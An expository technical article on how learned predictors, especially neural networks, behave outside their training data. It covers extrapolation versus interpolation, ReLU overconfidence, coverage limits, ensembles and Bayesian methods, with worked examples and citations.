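# Uncertainty estimates and error bounds for learned predictors outside their training data

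## What does it mean for a prediction to lie outside the training data?

A learned predictor is a function that a computer fits to example inputs and outputs and then uses to predict the output for a new input. It might predict a crystal's energy from its structure, or the fall in a patient's blood pressure after treatment from the patient's record. Scientists and engineers also train predictors, known as surrogates, to imitate simulations that take too long to run. People often apply a predictor to cases that resemble none of its examples. It still returns an answer, which can be badly wrong. An uncertainty estimate is a figure the predictor outputs for how wrong its answer may be, such as a standard deviation or an interval. An error bound is a proven upper limit on the error, valid whenever its stated assumptions hold.

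Statistical theory treats the training inputs as random draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. Its support is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. If the training inputs are temperatures drawn evenly between 0 and 30 degrees, the support is that range. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define extrapolation as inference about a function at inputs outside the support, and interpolation as inference inside it. In one of their examples, a drug trial enrols only adults, so a conclusion about infants is an extrapolation in age.

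A predictor's inputs can follow a new distribution without leaving the support of the training distribution. Suppose a hospital trains a predictor on adults of all ages, most of them in their thirties, and then uses it in a ward where most patients are seventy. The training data still contain seventy-year-olds, and a statistician can give their records more weight. Such corrections usually assume a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and output stays the same. Pfister and Bühlmann point out that this assumption suffices only when the support of the new distribution lies inside that of the old one, and that otherwise predictions can be "arbitrarily wrong". Reweighting can't correct predictions for infants, for example, because the training data contain no infant records.

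The boundary between inside and outside the training data is less sharp for a finite data set than in theory, because a region can belong to the support of the training distribution and still be effectively unseen. For example, if a region holds 0.1% of the distribution, 100 random draws miss it entirely about 90% of the time.

### Functions that agree on the data and diverge beyond it

A one-variable example shows why the support matters. Suppose the true function is $f(x) = x^3$ and all training inputs lie between −2 and 2. Let $g$ equal $x^3$ on that range and $x^3 + 100(|x| - 2)^2$ outside it. The two functions agree everywhere on the support, and $g$ has no jump or kink where the extra term begins. But at $x = 3$, $f$ gives 27 and $g$ gives 127. Replacing 100 with any other number would change the gap at 3 to that number. Data from between −2 and 2 cannot distinguish between these functions,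 however plentiful and noise-free the data are.

Held-out error, the usual check on a predictor, does not reveal the difference between $f$ and $g$ either. Developers set aside some of the examples, fit the predictor to the rest, and measure its error on the examples set aside. Those examples come from the training distribution, so they also lie between −2 and 2, where $f$ and $g$ have the same error.

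In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) fitted several kinds of model to data from a cubic curve on this same range. Beyond the edge of the data, a linear model continued in a straight line and a forest of decision trees predicted a constant. A small neural network matched the training data almost perfectly but behaved arbitrarily outside them. Pfister and Bühlmann fitted straight lines to two data sets, one from a linear relation and one from a curved relation, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30 respectively. Despite the similar errors, only the line fitted to the linear relation extrapolated well, and the other was misleading outside the data.

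Only an assumption about the function can narrow the choice. Shen and Meinshausen measure how much an assumption narrows it by the worst disagreement that it still allows. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that satisfy the assumption and $\mathcal{X}$ the support. Their measure at distance $\delta$ is

$$U_{\mathcal{F}}(\delta) = \sup_{x:\, d(x,\mathcal{X}) \le \delta} \;\; \sup_{f,g \in \mathcal{F}:\, f = g \text{ on } \mathcal{X}} |f(x) - g(x)|,$$

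which is the largest gap, within $\delta$ of the support, between two permitted functions that agree everywhere on the support. For linear functions it is zero, since the values on the support fix the whole line. For functions whose slope never exceeds $L$ in size it is $2L\delta$: each function can move at most $L\delta$ away from their shared value at the edge, and the two can move in opposite directions. For functions that need only be monotone, so that they never turn back, it is infinite. This ambiguity differs from the error that comes from having few examples, because it remains even for someone who knows the function exactly on the whole support.

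### The edge of the data in many dimensions

When a predictor has only one input, a plot shows where the training data end. Images, molecules and weather maps have thousands of inputs, so "outside" needs a definition that a computer can check. A common definition uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it looks like a rubber band stretched around the points. A prediction is called interpolation if the new point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

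Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that if extrapolation means predicting outside the convex hull of the training data, nearly every prediction from high-dimensional data is an extrapolation. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, and extra dimensions add more directions in which this can happen. For points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, they cite a theorem that puts the threshold at about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points, or roughly ten trillion at $d = 100$. With far fewer training points than that, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull.

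This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the inner ball with 95% of the radius holds only 0.6% of the volume. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the hull definition and concluded that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the new inputs come from the training distribution.

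Whether a point counts as outside the training data can depend on whether we use the hull or the support. A new draw from the training distribution lies in the support by definition, but in high dimension it almost always lies outside the hull. If the data form a ring, the centre of the ring is inside the hull but outside the support.

The hull test may be more informative when applied to a neural network's features, the internal numbers it computes from an input and uses to produce its final output. Balestriero and colleagues repeated the test on the features of a trained image network. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% to 95% of the test images fell inside the hull, depending on the image collection. With 30 features, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for two collections of photographs. The researchers concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to performance,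 since networks correctly classify many images outside the hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the number of features overstates how many independent ways the data vary. The paper used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on the 128 features of some small image classifiers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data in the compressed space. With 16 numbers, only about half did, and distance to the nearest training point predicted correct classification more reliably than hull membership.

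Distance or density in a learned feature space is therefore a common substitute for the support. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) show what it can add in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They removed one group of materials at a time from the training data, such as all materials containing a given element, and tested predictors on the missing group. Most results were good across more than 700 such tests. One neural network reached an $R^2$ above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, in 85% of the tests that removed a single element from one large database.

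They then projected the network's features onto a plane and estimated the density of training data around each test material. When magnesium was left out of training, 76% of the magnesium structures still lay in regions that the training data covered well. When oxygen was left out, 87% of the oxygen structures lay outside such regions, and $R^2$ for those structures was close to 0. A material can therefore contain an element missing from the training data and still lie close to training examples in the feature space. On average, error rose as the estimated density fell, but density only loosely predicted the error for individual materials.

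Feature distance can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because training gives a network no reason to learn features that its task does not need. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the dogs' features were close to those of the cats. The researchers scored each picture by its feature distance from the training classes. The probability that a random dog picture scored as more unusual than a random picture from a familiar class was 0.537, while random scoring would give 0.5.

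Distance from the training data can also overstate how hard a point is to predict. Pfister and Bühlmann note that if the true function depends only on the first input, a point can lie far from all the data along the other inputs and still be easy to predict.

### Error, noise and ignorance

The error of a prediction is its difference from the true output, which the user does not yet have. The user must rely on an uncertainty estimate instead, and the estimate and the error need not rise and fall together. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives an example where both rise. A model trained on a sine curve between −π and π fails outside that range, and its reported uncertainty increases there. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, caution that this increase depends on the method, since most procedures are calibrated only for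 inputs from the training distribution. A predictor is overconfident when it reports less uncertainty than its errors warrant.

Uncertainty about an output has two sources. One is noise in the data, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty: repeated measurements at the same input give different outputs. The other is ignorance of the function, or epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues separate them with a standard identity for the variance of an output $y$ at input $x$:

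$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a candidate function, and the averages run over the candidates that remain plausible after training. The noise term is the average variance of outcomes around each candidate's prediction, and the ignorance term is the variance of the predictions across candidates. If two equally plausible candidates predict 10 and 14, each with a noise variance of 1, the noise term is 1, the ignorance term is 4, and the total is 5. Outside the training data the ignorance term should dominate, but it measures disagreement only among the candidates under consideration. If all of them are straight lines, they may agree closely far from the data while the true curve bends away from them.

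The division also depends on the model. A die roll is noise to anyone who doesn't track the die's motion, but Haußmann and colleagues observe that enough microscopic detail would make it predictable. *Position* (2025) adds that errors from a poorly chosen class of functions count as noise under some definitions and as ignorance under others.

Many authors define ignorance as the uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small counterexample. The input is either 0 or 1, and every training example has input 0, where the output is a fair coin flip. At input 1, the output equals a hidden bit that has no influence at input 0. A single observation at input 1 would reveal the bit, so the uncertainty there is pure ignorance, yet no number of further examples at input 0 would reduce it.

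More data of the same kind can make predictions outside the training data worse. In tests on materials by Li and colleagues, enlarging a training set of hydrogen-free structures from ten thousand to a million raised the average error on hydrogen compounds fivefold.

### Coverage, bounds and usefulness

Many methods report uncertainty as an interval. A method's coverage is the share of cases in which its interval contains the true value. If intervals labelled 95% contain the true value only 80% of the time, the method is overconfident. Calibration is the corresponding idea for probabilities. Of the events to which a calibrated predictor gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen.

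Coverage is normally an average over inputs, and an average can hide a group for which the method always fails. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose 95% intervals are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25. This can happen if the under-25s make up 5% of patients and the intervals succeed for everyone else. Conformal intervals, which take their width from the errors on held-out calibration examples, have this kind of average guarantee. The problem is more severe for extrapolation, because inputs outside the support of the training distribution have no weight in an average over it, so a method can have 95% coverage and still fail on every one of those inputs.

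A patient would prefer coverage at one input, meaning a 95% chance of a correct interval for people with exactly that patient's record. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that, when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees such coverage for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length. They also consider a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every subgroup that holds at least a tenth of the population, and show that a method can do essentially no better than to give everyone 99.5% intervals.

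A bound or interval is valid if it holds at least as often as stated, and informative if it is also narrow enough to support a decision. An infinitely long interval is valid, because it always contains the true value, but it is not informative. Haußmann and colleagues make the same point about forecasts, which can be perfectly calibrated but too diffuse to be useful in practice.

An error bound limits the error at every input where its assumptions hold, whereas a 95% statistical interval is guaranteed only a long-run frequency and may miss in one case out of twenty. The bound's assumptions may restrict how fast the function can change, or they may come from a governing equation. In the second case, the bound uses the residual, which is the amount by which the prediction fails to satisfy the equation.

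To apply the slope limit from earlier, suppose a temperature predictor is exact on the support, and neither its prediction nor the true temperature changes by more than 5 degrees per unit of input. The error is then at most $2 \times 5 \times 0.1 = 1$ degree at 0.1 units beyond the data, and at most 20 degrees at 2 units. Both bounds are valid, but only the 1-degree bound is informative for an engineer who must keep a part within 3 degrees of its target. If the true temperature instead climbs by 20 degrees per unit just beyond the data, the error can exceed both bounds, and no measurement inside the support would reveal this.

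## Why do neural networks stay confident far from their training data?

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function, its activation. A common activation is the ReLU, $\max(0, t)$, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer outputs a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

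$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

A network's confidence is the largest of the class probabilities it outputs. Users often treat it as an uncertainty estimate, so it should fall as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in ReLU networks it almost always rises towards 1 instead.

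### How the confidence of a ReLU network tends to 1

Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two classes, and the score of the first class exceeds the score of the second by

$$g(x) = \max(0, x-1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x-2).$$

Two ReLU units are enough to compute this gap. It is zero up to $x = 1$, rises with slope 1 until $x = 2$, and equals $0.5x$ after that. With two classes, the softmax confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap. If the training data end at $x = 3$, the confidence there is 0.82. It rises to 0.993 at $x = 10$ and 0.99995 at $x = 20$, although no training example lies near either point. These values depend only on the slope of the last straight piece.

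Every ReLU network consists of such straight pieces. For a given input, each unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many patterns, and these divide the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. In region $l$ the scores are $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where the matrix $V^l$ has one row per class. Convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this structure, as does the "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of removing them.

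Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outward along a ray from the origin. Once the ray leaves a region it cannot return, because a convex region that contains two points of the ray also contains everything between them. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the score of class $k$ grows at the constant rate $v_k \cdot x$, where $v_k$ is that class's row of $V^l$. If class $k$ has the largest rate, its probability is

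$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \ne k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_r)\cdot x \,+\, a_r - a_k}}.$$

Each exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the probability tends to 1.

The theorem's only condition is that no region's matrix $V^l$ has two identical rows. It makes no assumptions about the training data or the network's accuracy. The result then holds for almost every $x$, and the exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest rate. The condition can fail, for example if every unit of some layer is off throughout an outer region, which makes the scores constant there. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network, and they knew of no way to train a network so that its scores are constant in every outer region.

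Adjusting the probabilities afterwards does not help. Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant $T$. In the example above, $T = 10$ moves the point of 0.993 confidence from $x = 10$ to $x = 100$. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because the distant inputs have high confidence.

Some other classifiers avoid the problem. A radial basis function network computes its scores from terms $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$, one for each training point $x_i$, and these vanish with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that all $K$ class probabilities lie within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

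$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)},$$

where $A$ measures how much the coefficients of two classes can differ in total. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 at distances beyond about 2.6.

The ReLU theorem concerns unlimited distances, but image pixels have a minimum and maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how far an input must go in practice by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled images fell outside the valid brightness range, but when the researchers projected them back into it, each of the four networks tested was still over 95% confident on more than 98% of them.

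### Straight lines, plateaus and the variance output

A regression network predicts a quantity, such as a temperature, and outputs the last layer's raw value without a softmax. If it uses ReLUs, its output therefore eventually follows a straight line along any ray. The argument from regions does not establish how soon this happens, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it happens almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there always had an $R^2$ above 0.99. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps, the slope differs from its final value by an amount inversely proportional to the distance.

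In the earlier example of $x^3$ with training inputs between −2 and 2, a network that continued with the slope at the edge, 12, would predict 44 at $x = 5$, where the true value is 125. More data inside the range would mainly improve the fit there. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted $x^2$ with twelve ReLU units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell about eightfold, mainly because the network placed its kinks better.

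A straight line is the right continuation if the true function is linear. Even then, whether a network learns that function outside its training data depends on where the training inputs lie. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough data and the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when they fixed one input coordinate or restricted some coordinates to negative values.

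How a network continues beyond its data depends on its activation. The tanh function squeezes any input into the range from −1 to 1. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that a tanh network tends to a constant along every ray. If such a network levelled off at the edge of the cubic data, it would predict 8 at $x = 5$. Neither a ReLU nor a tanh network can continue a sine wave, so the researchers proposed the activation $x + \sin^2 x$. A network with this activation continued the wave at the right frequency, because its form already allows for a periodic function.

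Many recent networks use smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as Swish and GELU, which approach the ReLU for large inputs. Ziyin and colleagues note that their proof of linear continuation extends to activations with this property. Rocha and colleagues measured a GELU network and found that it diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other. This is possible because a network can have units with weights of either sign, so that some are active on each side.

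Some regression networks have a second output, meant as an uncertainty estimate. They predict a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and training minimises the average over the examples of

$$\log \sigma(x)^2 + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{\sigma(x)^2}.$$

At a training input, the second term penalises a $\sigma$ that is too small for the errors there, and the first term penalises one that is too large. Outside the training data there are no errors to fit, and the network extrapolates $\sigma$ as it extrapolates $\mu$.

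For example, suppose a ReLU network for the cubic function outputs $\log \sigma$, which keeps $\sigma$ positive. The measurements become less noisy towards the edge of the data, so $\log \sigma$ is 0 at $x = 2$ and falls by 0.5 per unit. If both outputs continue as straight lines, then at $x = 10$ the network predicts 104 with a standard deviation of 0.018, while the true value is 1,000. If the noise had increased towards the edge, the standard deviation would have grown, but this growth would have had nothing to do with the missing data. Even a perfect extrapolation of $\sigma$ would describe only the noise in the measurements, not uncertainty about the function. Other methods estimate that uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks.

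### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues proposed training classifiers to have low confidence on inputs that cannot belong to any class. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of real images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. For these images, training pushes all the class probabilities towards equality. A stronger version changes each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to search for the image near each noise image that gets the highest confidence, and trains on that image instead.

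They compared both versions with standard training on CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean confidence on several kinds of test image. With ten classes, the lowest possible mean is 0.1.

| Test images | Standard training | Noise training | Worst-case noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
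| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Both versions removed the false confidence on ordinary noise without reducing accuracy on the original task, and the stronger one also removed it on altered noise. Neither had any real effect on photographs of unfamiliar subjects, which are more likely than noise to cause mistakes.

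The results were better when the unfamiliar images differed more from the training images. For a network trained on handwritten digits, worst-case noise training cut the mean confidence on grey photographs from 49.2% to 10.1%. According to the supplement to *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions*, the highest confidence on any of these photographs fell from 99.60% to 40.41%. On handwritten letters, the mean fell only from 82.1% to 75.2%, though some letters look like digits.

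The trained networks still use ReLU units, so the theorem applies to them. On CIFAR-10, worst-case noise training raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the factor after this training was only 9.9.

Other researchers have looked for better examples to train on. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, working at about the same time as Hein and colleagues, used real images from large collections instead of noise. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) argues that most methods choose such examples by rules of thumb and do not target the ambiguous regions where overconfidence is most likely. Its method constructs examples in those regions using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for transforming one distribution into another with the least total movement. All these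 methods require choosing examples in advance, and none guarantees low confidence on inputs unlike those examples.

Another approach changes the network itself by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all those values by ten therefore changes nothing in the layers that follow. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network below a finite bound at every input. Without it, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights, since other weights can fit the same data equally well and still give unbounded outputs.

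In one test, Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks on proteins below a certain surface area and predicted a structural measure for larger ones. $R^2$ on the larger proteins was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without it, while the two performed about equally on proteins of the sizes seen in training. They stress that a bounded prediction need not be correct, for example when the true trend continues to rise. Bounded scores do not ensure low confidence in a classifier either, because a gap of 10 between two scores already gives a confidence of 0.99995.

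### When outputs drift to a cautious constant

In experiments on images and text, networks often become less confident far from their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become more unusual, a network's outputs often approach a constant close to the best prediction one could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. For a network with a variance output, it is the mean and variance of all the training targets.

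The researchers tested eight datasets, with changes such as added noise, blur, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by new users. To measure how unusual the new inputs were, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' average outputs came to the constant. The pattern held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers. In examples with rotated digits and noisy photographs, the predicted variance rose, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

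Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's features. Training makes each layer's weights respond to the few directions in which the features of familiar inputs vary. The features of unusual inputs lie partly outside those directions, so the weights pass on a weaker signal that fades further with each layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant.

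The drift can make a system more careful if the constant corresponds to a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 point for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, which is below the 0 for abstaining, so a network that outputs these averages abstains. These networks abstained more often as the images became less like the training data. Ordinary classifiers almost never did, since abstaining is never the correct label in their training data.

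But an unusual input can also keep or even strengthen the features that drive a confident prediction. Digits that the researchers had altered to mislead a classifier produced stronger features than normal digits did, and outputs further from the constant. In a network that estimated age from faces, blur brought the outputs closer to the constant, but scattered bright and dark pixels moved them away and raised the predicted age. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

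These findings are compatible with the ReLU theorem because the two concern different ways of moving away from the training data. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues covers inputs of length at most 1, whereas the theorem lets the length grow without limit. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 1,000 multiplies every score by 1,000. For example, an unfamiliar image might have such weak features that two class scores differ by only 0.01, giving a confidence of 0.5025. Multiplying the image by 1,000 raises the difference to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995.

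Drift to a constant is therefore most likely when a high-dimensional input has an unfamiliar pattern but an ordinary magnitude, as with a noisy photograph. Straight-line growth is more likely when a quantity the network relies on, such as pressure or dose, goes beyond its training range. Dimension also matters, according to Ziomek and colleagues, because training inputs in very high dimension tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another, so the conditions under which their theory guarantees runaway growth rarely hold. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet predict when, or how far, a network will drift to the constant.

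The drift is also often incomplete. The mean confidence of Hein and colleagues' standard digit network fell from 0.991 on digits to 0.463 on noise, still far above the 0.1 of a uniform prediction over ten classes. Their CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.825 on noise.

Even a network whose output is constant far from its training data can be confident. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled examples and predict labels for new rows without further training. The paper assumes that such a model gives nearly equal weight to all the examples when a new row is far from them. All distant rows then receive the same prediction, and its accuracy is the share of those rows that happen to have the predicted label.

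Even the best constant prediction reflects only the outputs seen in training. For the cubic function with inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, that prediction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3. At $x = 5$, the true value is 125, which is more than 40 standard deviations from the mean.

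## Can ensembles and Bayesian methods tell when a model is extrapolating?

Many functions can fit the training data equally well but give different predictions outside it, and a single network represents only one of them. Ensembles and Bayesian methods make predictions with many of these functions and use the spread as an uncertainty estimate. In tests, the spread often grew as inputs moved away from the training data, but usually too slowly to cover the error.

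### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of predictors that a developer trains for the same task with some variation. If its $S$ members predict $y_1, \dots, y_S$ for an input, the ensemble's prediction and uncertainty estimate are their mean and standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} y_s, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(y_s - \mu)^2}.$$

*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to make an ensemble's members differ. A random-initialisation ensemble starts each network from different random weights. A bootstrap ensemble trains each network on a different random resample of the data. A snapshot ensemble uses copies of one network saved at different points late in its training. A dropout ensemble also needs only one trained network, and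 switches off a different random subset of its units for each prediction.

The cubic function from earlier shows how the estimate can be too low. Suppose three ReLU networks fit $x^3$ between −2 and 2, then continue as straight lines outside that range, with slopes 11, 12 and 13.

| Input | Ensemble mean | Standard deviation | True value | Error divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
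| 3 | 20 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 44 | 3 | 125 | 27 |
| 10 | 104 | 8 | 1,000 | 112 |

The standard deviation grows with distance and ranks the three errors correctly, but the errors grow faster. The members disagree about the slope, but none of them bends upwards, because they all use ReLUs. With tanh networks that level off near 8, the standard deviation would stop growing.

Adding more members of the same kind does not solve this problem. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from random variation in training, uncertainty from limited data, and misspecification, where even the best function in the chosen class differs from the truth. Random initialisation reveals the first and bootstrapping reveals the second, but neither reveals an error that every member shares. Repulsive ensembles add a training penalty for similar predictions, but they compute it on batches of training data, so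 it does not directly control how the members differ elsewhere.

Varying the architecture of the networks in an ensemble may help more. In *Uncertainty quantification methods for ML-based surrogate models of scientific applications*, Basu, Hao and colleagues (2022) fitted $x^2 + y^2$ with data from a central square and predicted it over a square twice as wide. An ensemble of 30 networks with different depths and widths gave conservative uncertainty estimates outside the data, while a Bayesian network underestimated its error. For a wave equation, they managed to train only ten networks, all with the same architecture, and this ensemble was overconfident. They attributed this to the lack of variation, although the task had also changed.

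### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its weights $w$. The training data $D$ turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as its reference method. This method draws random samples of the weights whose distribution converges to the true posterior, but it takes a great deal of computation. Variational inference takes less computation and fits a simple distribution to the posterior, often an independent normal distribution for each weight. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the weights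 of a trained network. Many researchers also treat dropout as an approximate Bayesian method.

A posterior can greatly understate the error when its model cannot represent the true function. Suppose the model allows only straight lines, and the data come from $y = x^3$ with inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2. The best-fitting line is $y = 2.4x$, which predicts 12 at $x = 5$, where the true value is 125. The posterior standard deviation of the line's height at that point is about 0.5 with 100 examples and about 0.05 with 10,000, but the error remains about 113.

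Averaging over weights can nevertheless limit confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues had proved that the confidence of a ReLU classifier tends to 1 along almost every ray. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two classes it is enough to treat the last layer as Bayesian. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that enter the last layer, and let that layer's weights have a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A standard approximation then gives a confidence of $1/(1 + e^{-|z|})$, where

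$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^{\top}\phi(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(x)}}.$$

The numerator is the average score, and the denominator grows with the score's standard deviation. Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to distance, so the numerator and denominator do too, and $z$ levels off. In the limit,

$$|z| \le \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

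where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the weights in the direction where they are most certain.

The usefulness of this limit depends on that variance. For a single feature equal to $x$ and a weight with mean 0.5, $z$ levels off at 1.6 if the weight's standard deviation is 0.5, which gives a confidence of 0.83. If the standard deviation is 0.05, $z$ levels off at 16 and the confidence is 0.9999999. With a Laplace approximation, a larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance partly by checking that the network had low confidence on noise images.

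In their tests, a last-layer Laplace approximation cut a network's mean confidence on greatly magnified noise from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the 50% minimum for two classes. The network distinguished two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. The theorem does not cover networks with more than two classes, and the results for those were mixed. On noise magnified 2,000 times, the method reduced the confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%, but the confidence of a network for handwritten digits stayed at 99.9%. Extending the approximation to all layers lowered the digit network's confidence to 55.6%.

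The benefit was smaller on realistic unfamiliar images. When the CIFAR-10 network was shown pictures of house numbers, the last-layer method lowered its mean confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%. Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 test images also fell, from 97.1% to 92.8%. The probability that a random CIFAR-10 test image got higher confidence than a random house-number picture rose only from 0.958 to 0.964.

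### When accurate averaging does worse

A closer approximation to the posterior can make predictions worse under a shift. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample a network's posterior. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the resulting Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the same network with standard training, but on heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the standard network.

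They explain the result with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black in the training data and have the value 0. A weight that multiplies one of these pixels has no effect on the fit, so the data give no information about it. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, the weight's posterior is the same as its prior. Standard training penalizes large weights, which pushes this weight to zero. If noise later brightens the corners, the standard network ignores them, but the Bayesian network multiplies them by random weights drawn from the prior.

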